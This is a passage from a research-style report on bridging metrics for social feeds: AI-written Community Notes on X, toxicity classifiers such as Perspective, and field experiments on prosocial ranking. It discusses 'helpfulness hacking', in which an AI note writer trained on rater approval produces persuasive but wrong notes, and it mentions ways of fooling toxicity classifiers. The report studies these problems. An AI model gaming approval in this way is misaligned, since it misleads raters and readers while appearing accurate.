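The reward is a prediction of approval, and approval is only a proxy for accuracy. Too much training on this reward could therefore make the notes worse, as happened with the answers in the chatbot experiments.

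Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes at X, acknowledge that a model trained this way may become very good at writing persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong, a problem they call "helpfulness hacking". Better models may also find respectable-looking evidence for nearly any claim, and notes may converge on a bland, inoffensive style. Too many AI notes could exhaust the volunteers who rate them, and human writers might lose interest and leave.

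Li and colleagues' main safeguard is that people still decide which notes X shows. This works well against a faulty reward model, since raters will reject a note that only the model scored highly. It works less well when raters like a note for the wrong reasons, because the AI writer has learned to win their approval. Li and colleagues therefore suggest helping raters, for instance by having one AI system attack a note and another defend it. They also suggest rewarding unusual notes as well as popular ones, to keep notes from becoming bland.

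### X's own AI writer

X now uses an AI writer trained on community feedback, called the Community Writer, which Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X displayed.

The system selects for approval at nearly every stage. One model picks posts likely to end up with a helpful note. Two versions of X's language model Grok, the ordinary Grok 4.20 and one trained on what people had found helpful in the past, then each write up to three drafts. Another model picks the draft from each that best addresses the post's claims without giving opinions. Further filters reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. After submission, the system checks the incoming ratings every 60 seconds and deletes notes that are doing badly.

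Outside developers who run AI writers have a similar incentive, because X sets each writer's daily quota by its hit rate, which is roughly the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% may submit 500.

Some of the filters also check substance. One compares screenshots of a note's sources with the images or video in the post, and rejects a note that calls a picture old unless a source shows the same picture. This should prevent some false corrections. But Miller and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes, assess the AI writer by approval, speed, views and the number of ratings it uses up, and do not compare the accuracy of its notes with that of human-written notes.

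A political campaign could use the same methods to write posts for a feed that rewards approval from both parties. It could generate many versions of a post, predict each party's reaction and publish the version likely to win the most approval from both. Posts need no sources, so the campaign would not have to pass the checks that X applies to notes. The chosen post might describe a dispute fairly, or it might be effective bridging-bait.

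### Higher approval

Early figures show that AI notes do well with raters. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, examined 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them, against 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that were rated either helpful or unhelpful, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes helpful, against 68.5% of the human notes. On political subjects, X displayed 15.8% of the AI notes and 5.7% of the human notes.

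These figures are not directly comparable, because AI accounts can write only about posts that X offers them, chiefly ones that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. Deleting failing notes before they receive a verdict, as the Community Writer did in June 2026, also raises a writer's share of favourable verdicts without improving its notes.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison. They built their own AI writer, published 1,614 notes with it over three months, and compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, so much of the AI advantage in Purnell's figures may come from the choice of posts. But the AI notes were at a disadvantage because they usually arrived later and had fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51 for human notes), and the formula lowers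 scores based on few ratings.

To remove this difference, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, 0.21 on average against 0.18. On a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"), neutral and left-leaning raters rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher, while right-leaning raters rated them only about 0.01 higher.

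### Accuracy

Raters' complaints give some idea of what they liked better about the AI notes. When people give a note a poor rating, they can tick reasons. The table shows how often they ticked each one, first in Purnell's data and then in Li and Bakker's comparison on the same posts:

| Complaint | All posts: AI | All posts: human | Same posts: AI | Same posts: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note not needed | 50.6% | 42.4% | 36.6% | 25.7% |
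| Opinion or speculation | 28.4% | 39.2% | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Argumentative or biased | 21.2% | 33.3% | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Incorrect | 31.9% | 31.6% | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Raters complained less about tone in AI notes than in human notes, and about the same share of complaints concerned errors. AI notes got somewhat fewer poor ratings overall in Purnell's data, so raters called them incorrect in about 10% of all their ratings, compared with 11% for human notes, a small difference compared with the gap in approval. The AI writers' typical fault was correcting things that needed no correction, such as jokes.

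Complaints only reflect raters' opinions, though, and a persuasive error would draw few of them. The sources a note cites are more independent evidence of its accuracy. Li and Bakker looked up the cited websites in a database that rates factual reliability from 0 to 5. The websites cited in AI notes averaged 3.48, compared with 3.21 for human notes. However, the database covered only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes, and a writer can misrepresent a reliable source.

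Raters do miss such misrepresentations. *Beyond the Crowd*, the study of health notes, examined 89 human-written notes that raters had found helpful but an automated check had marked as incorrect. Two experts traced the errors mainly to claims that the sources did not support, misread sources, and conclusions that were too broad. The researchers attribute the missed errors to raters rewarding fluent writing, but the study did not vary how fluent the notes were, so other explanations are possible. For example, raters may not have opened the links.

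If fluency does win approval, an AI writer trained on ratings can easily raise its reward without getting more facts right. But AI notes are not necessarily less accurate than human notes before such training. In the same study, 75% of the human notes that raters had found helpful passed the automated check for relevance and correctness. When OpenAI's o3 model found its own sources and wrote notes on the same posts, 94% passed, compared with 53% for a much smaller model, Ministral-8B. The check was run by another language model, GPT-4.1, which may share other models' biases and blind spots. More importantly, neither o3 nor Li and Bakker's writer had been trained on Community Notes ratings, so their results show how accurate a capable model can be before anyone trains it for approval.

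Criticism from raters may be a better training signal than a score alone. Since February 2026, X has let contributors suggest changes to notes drafted by Grok. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. Grok most often adopted suggestions that corrected facts or added context. Scores rose most after revisions that incorporated a challenge to the note's main claim, which suggests that raters respond to substance as well as style. Even so, X displayed these notes less often than those written by people or AI alone, partly because too few people rated them. The scores still measure approval, so a higher score does not prove that the revised claim was right.

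It is not clear that the other risks Li and colleagues named have occurred. People wrote between about 60,000 and 70,000 notes in each full month that Purnell studied, even as the number of AI notes grew from 93 to more than 8,000 a month. The Community Writer's notes make up 52% of those displayed but receive only 22% of all ratings, so they have not overwhelmed the raters either. However, fewer ratings per note mean fewer chances for someone to spot a mistake. By June 2026, people had proposed no notes on 42% of the posts with a helpful note. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people were satisfied with the AI note, but people may instead have stopped bothering with posts where an AI writer had already proposed a note.

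AI notes have matched or beaten human notes on approval, but nobody has shown whether training for approval makes them more or less accurate. X already has pairs of notes that could be used to test this. On a random 10% of posts, the Community Writer could submit two notes, one by the version of Grok trained on community feedback and one by the ordinary version. Fact-checkers could grade these pairs without knowing which version wrote each note. The comparison would not isolate the effect of training for approval, because it would cover only notes that had passed X's filters and because the special training also aimed to improve research. But if the trained version won more approval and made more errors, that would be a strong sign of a Goodhart failure.

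## Do civility and toxicity classifiers measure respectful disagreement?

Civility and toxicity classifiers score the words of a post instead of people's reactions to it, so a platform can use them to avoid the problem of fake raters. But the classifiers use only the text, and people can write courteously about opponents they despise.

### How a comment becomes a score

The best-known classifier is Perspective, which produced the toxicity scores for replies to American politicians. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation.

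To build such a classifier, developers collect comments and pay people to label them. One of the datasets that Jigsaw lists has 100,000 comments from Wikipedia, each with ten annotations. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) explain that raters call each comment "very toxic", "toxic" or "not toxic", or say they are unsure. If three raters out of ten find a comment toxic, the model learns to give it a score of 0.3. It can then score any new text. A ranker might sort posts by this score, or subtract a multiple of it from each post's total in the value model.

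Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. They found that Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude and also likely to drive people away, but its instructions let annotators apply the label for either reason alone. They also warn against reading a score as a level of agreement or severity, because Jigsaw adjusted the scale to a test set in which half the comments were toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only 50% of participants agreed that content was toxic when Perspective put the probability at 90%. A ranker that sorts by toxicity alone only needs the scores to be in the right order, but one that hides posts above a threshold, or adds the score to other signals, also depends on the scale.

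Hi-Network's *Google's Jigsaw subsidiary adds AI tools to build a nicer internet* (2024) reported that Jigsaw added experimental "bridging attributes" in April 2024. These include compassion, curiosity, reasoning and personal story (whether the writer draws on their own experience). Jigsaw's research group released 11,973 labelled comments as Conversation AI's *Bridging Comments Benchmark Dataset*. Two of the rankers in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* used these attributes. The attributes come closer to the bridging goal than toxicity does, since a post about the weather can be free of toxicity without showing any curiosity about other people's opinions. But they are still properties of the text, and a writer can ask a curious-sounding question without wanting to hear the answer.

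At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will close on 31 December 2026 and that users will get no help moving to a replacement. Its approach will remain in use because other classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's data, including Detoxify, an open-source model that many researchers use.

### Tone and contempt

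Rudeness differs from contempt for a group. Papacharissi (2004), in *Democracy online*, argued that heated argument can be good for democracy, and reserved the word "uncivil" for messages that threaten democracy, deny people their rights or stereotype social groups. Rossini, in *Beyond Incivility*, draws a similar distinction in terms that are now more common. *Incivility* is a rude or disrespectful tone, such as swearing or name-calling, which a writer could remove without changing the substance of the message. *Intolerance* is in the substance itself, and includes discrimination, threats and denying a group equal rights.

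Here are four invented posts from a dispute about housing refugees in a small town:

| | Accepts the refugees' equal standing | Denies it |
|---|---|---|
| **Polite** | "I understand the worry about rents, but I think we have room for these families." | "With respect, people from that culture are unsuited to public life and should never have a vote here." |
| **Rude** | "This plan is bloody stupid. The nearest school with any places is ten miles away." | "Shut up. That filthy lot should never get a vote." |

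A score that measures tone perfectly ranks both polite posts above both rude ones. It therefore ranks the polite proposal to deny refugees the vote too high and the rude complaint about schools too low. The complaint gives supporters of the plan a reason they may not have considered, and it doesn't attack anyone's right to live in the town.

Incivility and intolerance often occur separately. Rossini's coders read 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news from 2015, posted on Facebook and news websites, and found 37.8% uncivil and 7.8% intolerant. Only 10.8% of the uncivil comments were also intolerant, while 48% of the intolerant ones were civil. Comments that disagreed with others or gave reasons for an opinion were more likely to be uncivil, so a ranker that demotes incivility will also demote some of the disagreement that bridging requires.

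By these figures, a perfect tone filter that hid every uncivil comment would remove more than a third of the discussion but reduce the share of intolerant comments only from 7.8% to about 6.0%.

Papacharissi's older and much smaller sample, 268 messages from political newsgroups, has a similar pattern. Of the 38 messages that attacked groups, rights or democracy, 21 were polite. But that count includes hostile uses of labels as mild as "liberal", so some of these messages may not have been very contemptuous.

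Tone is a better guide to intolerance in other material. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) labelled 2,030 memes separately for tone and intolerance. Of these, 13% were uncivil but tolerant, 6% were civil but intolerant, and 31% were both uncivil and intolerant. Removing the uncivil memes would cut the intolerant share from 37% of all the memes to about 11% of those left. The memes came from a collection built to test hate detection, so crude attacks are probably more common there than in an ordinary feed. A tone score that seems valid on one set of posts may therefore be nearly useless on another.

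### Errors on real posts

Toxicity classifiers respond to more than tone. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give the example "Women are not as smart as men", which contains no rude words but scores 0.63 for toxicity on Detoxify. In larger tests, however, rude words raise scores much more than polite contempt does. Bruns (2024), in *Reviewing the Performance of Automated Incivility Classifiers*, summarises a talk in which Rossini compared automated scores with human coding of more than 42,000 British and American tweets about immigration. Profanity and insults got the highest toxicity scores, while discrimination and hostility did not score highly.

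Perspective also does badly at detecting political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of Congress in which its F1 score against human coders never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that are flagged, so it would be 0.33 if both shares were one in three. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, had already found Perspective inadequate for news.

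Some errors fall mainly on particular groups. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues showed that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English or came from users who identified as African American. The training labels were part of the cause, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was in. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective has the same bias and also tends to flag slurs that gay and transgender people use among themselves in a friendly way.

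An early version of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces this kind of error to the training data, in which most comments that named a race, religion or gender were labeled toxic, so the model learned to associate such words with abuse. Scores also vary by language. Hartmann and colleagues mention an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

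People can also manipulate a classifier's score deliberately by making small changes to their text. Researchers found in 2017 that misspelling an insult, or putting a full stop in the middle of it, could sharply lower its Perspective score. A 2018 paper showed that removing the spaces between words and adding the word "love" could mislead hate-speech classifiers. Developers can correct for known tricks, but they have to keep retraining the model because slurs and coded terms keep changing.

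Sarcasm and coded language are harder to classify because their meaning depends on what the reader knows. "What a lovely neighbourhood this used to be" may be nostalgia or a remark about the people who have moved in. Perspective scores each text without the conversation around it or any information about the writer or the target. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it systematically misses implicit hate speech. It also wrongly flags people who quote an insult to condemn it.

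### Language models as raters

A language model can follow a longer definition, which helps with some of these errors. The study *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) had GPT-4.1 score politicians' tweets from 0 to 3 based on the author's own attitude, so a politician who quotes an insult to condemn it should not be penalised. Criticism of a policy without insults gets 0. A call to exclude a social group gets 3, the worst score, so the courteous post about denying refugees the vote should also get 3. Motte studied tweets by members of Congress from 2017 to 2022, using both Perspective and a language model with a definition of toxicity that excludes respectful criticism.

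Separating labels for tone and intolerance also helps. Herrmann and colleagues found that open-source models trained on a single "hateful" label missed harmful memes at a much higher rate than they wrongly flagged harmless ones. The gap between the two error rates was 0.74 in one model and 0.54 in another. With separate labels, the gaps fell to 0.42 and 0.28. The models still missed harmful memes more often than they flagged harmless ones, which in a feed would mean ranking harmful memes too high.

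A better definition does not remove dialect bias if the model has learned from biased text or labels. Rossini, in the talk that Bruns summarises, warned that language models could reproduce existing ideas about what counts as uncivil. Hartmann and colleagues add that whoever writes the prompt for these models chooses the definition, and that developers document changes to prompts no better than changes to older models. If a platform rewords its prompt, its civility figures can change even though the posts stay the same.

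### Sorting a feed by civility

Most of these errors exist before anyone optimises for the civility score. Ranking posts by that score makes the errors matter more, because the top-scoring posts include those the classifier overrates most.

Suppose 2% of political posts express contempt in calm, formal prose, and that these posts get higher civility scores than all the others because sincere arguments usually contain a few heated words. If a platform shows only the top half of political posts by civility, 4% of the posts shown will be politely contemptuous. The share rises to 20% if it shows only the top tenth, and to 100% if it shows only the top 2%. Real classifiers probably give some of these posts lower scores, as Detoxify did with the sentence about women. But if polite contempt is more common near the top of the ranking than in the whole pool, stricter selection can still increase its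 share. Bland posts can gain in the same way, since they contain nothing that could offend.

Selecting the highest-scoring posts also magnifies small biases. Suppose civility scores are normally distributed and posts in a minority dialect score 0.3 standard deviations lower than equally respectful posts in standard English. A post in the dialect is then 76% as likely as one in standard English to reach the top half of the ranking, 57% as likely to reach the top tenth, and 43% as likely to reach the top hundredth. A bias that looks tolerable in a test of average scores can therefore remove most of a group's posts from the part of the feed that people see.

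These results follow from the assumed errors, even if nobody changes how they write. Whether creators would adapt to a civility score is less certain, because the evidence comes from other settings. Political parties said they had become more negative when Facebook rewarded comments, and raters complained less about the tone of AI-written Community Notes than about the tone of human-written ones, but found about as many errors in both. It is reasonable to infer that a politician whose reach depended on a civility score would stop calling opponents idiots and instead express regret that they lack the capacity to understand the issue. The score would rise, but readers would still learn that their opponents deserve contempt.

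Language models make such rewriting easy. They may also soften the tone of debate without bringing people's positions closer. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that they increase ideological polarization while reducing affective polarization. That result is compatible with bridging, but the study used Detoxify's toxicity score as one of its measures of affective polarization, so part of the apparent improvement in feeling reflects less toxic wording.

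Groups whose writing already scores badly would have to change it most. Someone who normally writes in African American English would have to switch to standard English to reach as many readers as before. Rossini notes that people in power have long called protest movements uncivil to dismiss them, and a civility ranker could automatically demote a movement's posts as uncivil.

### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

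Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested how seeing less toxic content affects users. In summer 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. After two weeks of observation, the extension spent six weeks hiding Facebook, Twitter and YouTube posts, comments and replies with a toxicity score above 0.3 from about half of the participants, chosen at random. It left no visible gap where content was hidden. The extension hid 7% of the text items, which lowered the average toxicity of what these participants saw by 73%.

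Participants used the platforms less. An index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, and time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. Participants saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent 1.8 minutes more a day on sites where the extension hid nothing, such as Reddit. A platform that removes toxicity may therefore lose money and send some of its users to a competitor.

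The participants' own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension did not alter what they wrote. This is the best evidence that tone spreads from person to person on real platforms. The researchers measured the change with toxicity scores, which do not show whether participants thought better of their opponents. Some of the drop may have occurred because participants could not reply in kind to insults they never saw.

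Not every experiment has found such a response. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment that turned off personalised recommendations. Users who had seen the most toxic posts then saw and shared fewer, while those who had seen the fewest saw more but did not share more. Showing civil users some toxic posts may affect sharing less than reducing the number shown to heavily exposed users.

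Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people, which separated hateful posts without swearing from profane posts without hate. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. They found the hateful post less entertaining than a similar harmless one, and there were signs that they wanted more money to read such posts again. They found the profane post more entertaining than its harmless counterpart and wanted no extra payment to read such posts again. Participants therefore responded differently to hate and profanity, a difference that a single toxicity score does not capture.

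In a second experiment, reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid posts with a Perspective score above 0.33 from some of 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression unexpectedly rose by 0.15 standard deviations and loneliness by 0.34. Hiding the same share of posts at random had no such effect. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the user's own side, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users rather than celebrities and organisations. The researchers suggest that toxic posts are often part of people's social lives, so hiding them cuts users off from what their friends and allies are arguing about.

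The researchers thought filtering the feed might also lead people to see society as less hostile. They found no support for this, even though the filter removed the posts it was meant to remove. Seeing society as less hostile is closer to the goal of bridging than a more civil tone is.

### The case for measuring tone

Tone measures still have practical advantages. Perspective was free, worked in 18 languages and returned a score in about a tenth of a second. A platform could use it to score every post in a feed, whereas most posts never get enough ratings to measure approval from both sides reliably. Such classifiers are also very good at telling toxic comments from harmless ones when the comments resemble their training data. In Jigsaw's public competition, Detoxify ranked a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one about 99% of the time.

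Unlike human raters, a fixed model also gives the same text the same score every time. Perspective lost some of this advantage because Jigsaw retrained it without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. A platform can avoid unannounced changes by running its own copy of an open model.

Tone may not be easier to label than intolerance. In Herrmann and colleagues' study, the two expert annotators agreed about equally well on both, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.77 for incivility and 0.78 for intolerance. Agreement with a trained non-expert was much lower, at about 0.4 for both. A platform that can get good labels for tone could therefore probably get them for intolerance too.

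The strongest argument for civility is that rudeness affects who takes part in a conversation. Research that Rossini reviews found that rude political discussion attracts people who enjoy a fight and puts off those who avoid conflict, and that readers find civil comments more persuasive. Engagement fell when researchers hid toxic posts. This is compatible with the research on rudeness, because an average over heavy users of social media can conceal a smaller group who would join in if the tone were milder. The fall still counts against Jigsaw's assumption that toxic comments generally make people leave. Whether a comment drives someone away depends partly on who reads it, but its toxicity score is the same for every reader.

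## Do people's attitudes improve when their feeds are ranked by prosocial metrics?

In three field experiments in the United States in 2024, researchers tested prosocial metrics by changing people's feeds and then asking them how they felt about their opponents. Participants' feelings improved slightly at best, and there was little sign of better understanding.

### Five rankers on three platforms

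*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* compared five rankers with the platforms' own ranking on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Participants installed a Chrome extension. Whenever they opened a feed, the extension sent the first posts, usually 50, to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the feed appeared. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so everyone had the same delay. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, and about 17,000 installed the extension. The sample consisted of the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and answered the first survey.

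Two of the rankers used the bridging attributes from Perspective. *Uprank Bridging* ordered posts and comments by the average of six attributes, including compassion and curiosity. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the score

S = B − ½P − ½T

where B is the same average, P is an average for divisive rhetoric such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and T is an average for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. The researchers dropped a seventh bridging attribute, nuance, because it turned out to measure mostly the length of a comment. Had they kept it, both rankers would have promoted long comments.

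The other three rankers won a competition. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of each feed with posts that went against expectations, such as one showing a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat. *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model predicted average members of both parties would value. *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news organisations with a range of political leanings, which made up at most 15% of what a user saw.

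### A small change in feelings

In a pooled analysis planned in advance, the five rankers lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations (95% interval −0.051 to −0.003). The index combines feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable participants were having friends from each party. On the thermometers alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 points, less than 4% of the average 40-point gap.

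That would undo about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization. One-off interventions, such as a conversation or a quiz, reduce the gap by 5.4 points on average. However, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* notes that their effects wear off, while a platform can run a ranker indefinitely.

The empathy questions come closest to the bridging goal. Participants rated how difficult they found it to see things from the other party's point of view, and how important they thought it was to try. Empathy changed by 0.012 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.067. These data are consistent with either a loss of empathy or a gain twice as large as the fall in polarization.

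The paper reports that general trust rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The question was about people in general, not political opponents. Its scale ran from 0 ("most people can be trusted") to 100 ("you can't be too careful"), so a positive effect means more trust only if the researchers reversed the answers before analysing them. The paper does not mention this step.

Support for partisan violence, beliefs about opponents' support for it, well-being and news knowledge did not change significantly overall. But when asked to tell true headlines from false ones, the test of news knowledge, non-Democrats scored 0.147 standard deviations lower under the prosocial rankers, while Democrats' scores barely changed. The researchers compared many subgroups, so this could be chance, but it is one of the stronger results among them (p < 0.01).

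Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, on questions such as whether they had felt a meaningful connection with others or seen something they considered bad for the world. The evidence for this decline is stronger than the evidence for lower polarization. With ten planned outcomes, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.005, which the decline in experience meets but the fall in polarization, at about 0.02, does not.

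Participants had little exposure to the rankers. They spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser, and the extension could not change the feeds on their phones. Participants completed about 60% of the follow-up surveys in the week before the election. By then, the three competition winners had been running for about a month on X and Reddit, and for as little as eight days on Facebook. Most of the answers therefore reflect much less exposure than the experiment's six-month length suggests. A platform that adopted one of these rankers might see a larger effect.

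It is also unclear which platform mattered most. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before the rankers started, polarization fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which is not significant. When the researchers added back people who used X for up to five minutes a week, the estimate returned to 0.027. A new ranker on X could hardly have affected such light users much, so the difference between the two estimates is probably mostly noise, and weak evidence that the changes to X caused most of the drop in polarization.

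### Warmer towards opponents, cooler towards allies

The thermometer gap apparently narrowed from both sides in this experiment. Feelings towards the other party improved by 0.025 standard deviations (−0.008 to 0.058), and feelings towards participants' own party worsened by 0.028 (−0.067 to 0.011). Neither change is significant on its own, and the thermometer gap alone is significant only at the 10% level. The polarization index averages the two changes, so at face value about half of its fall came from people liking their own party less.

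Cooler feelings towards one's own party are not necessarily bad, because engagement ranking may have made them too warm. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's ranker selected with tweets in chronological order. The ranked tweets made users feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and better about their own, by 0.08. Based on those figures, a ranker that undid this effect would make people warmer towards their opponents and cooler towards their own side, with the added warmth towards opponents making up about two-thirds of the total change. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge it made up about half, but the estimates are too imprecise to make much of the difference.

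However, the thermometer gap can also narrow because people cool towards their own party, without learning anything about the other one. If a platform used the gap to decide which rankers to launch, it could favor rankers that show each party's supporters embarrassing stories about their own party. The gap would then be a proxy metric with the same problems as a bridging score.

### Comparing the rankers

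These are the estimates for each ranker, in standard deviations, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors in the paper's supplement:

| Ranker | Affective polarization | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068 (−0.103 to −0.033) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 (−0.053 to 0.021) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.064 (−0.097 to −0.031) |
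| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 (−0.062 to 0.012) |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 (−0.045 to 0.025) |
| All five pooled | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) | −0.038 (−0.062 to −0.014) |

Only the first two rankers reduced polarization significantly, but the experiment was too small to distinguish any of the five from one another, so it doesn't follow that those two work and the others don't. For example, the interval for one Uprank ranker excludes zero and the interval for the other does not, yet their estimates differ by little more than one standard error, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between them. The researchers suggest that demoting outrage may help more than promoting compassion, but the two Uprank rankers may also have the same effect.

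Diverse Approval, which is based on the best-known bridging metric, had the smallest estimated effect. The ranker used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to estimate each party's approval of each post on a scale from 1 to 5, and a post qualified if it scored at least 3 for both. The researchers did not systematically check these scores against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats. Approval from both sides may do nothing for people's feelings, the model may have guessed wrong, or the feeds may have changed too little. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the interval for Diverse Approval includes effects as large as those of the two most successful rankers.

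The ranker that favored posts a model expected both parties to find engaging was also the only one that reduced the time people spent on X, by half a minute a day from an average of three minutes. The other four increased it. Posts predicted to engage both parties apparently don't always keep people on the platform.

The Challenging Stereotypes ranker was intended to correct exaggerated beliefs about opponents. One planned outcome measured such a belief by asking participants how much they thought their opponents supported political violence. Under this ranker, the answers rose by 0.072 standard deviations (−0.001 to 0.145), although the aim was to lower them. With five rankers and eight survey outcomes, a few results like this are likely to occur by chance, but the experiment still provides no support for the theory behind the ranker.

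Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization, but its designers had mainly hoped to increase news knowledge, which did not improve (−0.089, interval −0.218 to 0.040). It also made people's experience worse. The researchers suggest that negative news may upset people and that posts from unfamiliar accounts may crowd out ones they value. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both filled part of the feed with posts from accounts users had not chosen to follow, account for most of the decline in experience. Diverse Approval also added such posts but caused no measurable decline, so unfamiliar accounts cannot be the whole explanation.

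The paper also doesn't report how much the posts people saw improved on the metrics. The two Uprank rankers moved posts by an average of about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50, but the researchers left the toxicity of the posts participants saw to a companion study. Uprank Bridging's weak result would count against the metric only if the bridging score of people's feeds rose without affecting their attitudes. Without such figures, it's also possible that the score barely rose.

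### Removing hostile posts from X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; a version was published in *Science* in 2025) tested a narrower metric and found a clearer effect. The researchers used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Before the intervention, such posts made up 10.6% of participants' feeds.

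The study included two experiments with a total of 1,256 participants, who used a browser extension on X for ten days in the summer of 2024. The first three days were a baseline. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group.

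Participants felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer when they saw fewer hostile posts (0.15 to 4.06), and 2.48 degrees colder when they saw more (−4.79 to −0.17). This shift in both directions is good evidence that the metric identifies posts that affect how people feel about their opponents. Three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so it is unlikely that many were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

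These 2.1 degrees and the 1.5 points in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* measure different things, although that paper treats their similarity as a sign that the results may be replicable. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants only about the other party, so none of their effect can come from cooler feelings towards participants' own side. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, warmer feelings towards opponents account for only about half of the change.

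The larger effect on X may be due to greater exposure to the intervention. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people with a reasonable amount of politics in their feeds and told them to use X every day in the browser. These participants spent an average of 44 minutes a day there, about five times as long as participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge spent on all three platforms. The metric may also have been stronger, since it specifically measured hostility between parties, while Perspective's attributes apply to any conversation.

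The effect appeared within days of the change in exposure, as Beckwith notes in a summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. When asked inside the feed, participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness, by about 5 and 4 points out of 100, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. That survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it cannot show whether the warmer feelings lasted beyond that day. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge also put questions in people's feeds, over a much longer period, and found no significant effects, though few participants answered them.

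The same classifier had already reduced polarization in a laboratory study that compared different rankings of a fixed feed. In such a study, every participant has the same posts available, so only the ranking differs, but participants don't see posts from their own friends or the accounts they follow. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge paper describes laboratory experiments with simulated platforms as inconclusive overall and warns that their results may not carry over to real platforms. For this metric, though, the field result was in the same direction as the laboratory result.

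Warmth toward the other party is still only part of the goal, and the study did not measure understanding or trust. Someone who no longer sees posts calling Republicans traitors may dislike Republicans a little less, but the ranker has not replaced those posts with ones that explain what Republicans think.

### A less divisive feed on Bluesky

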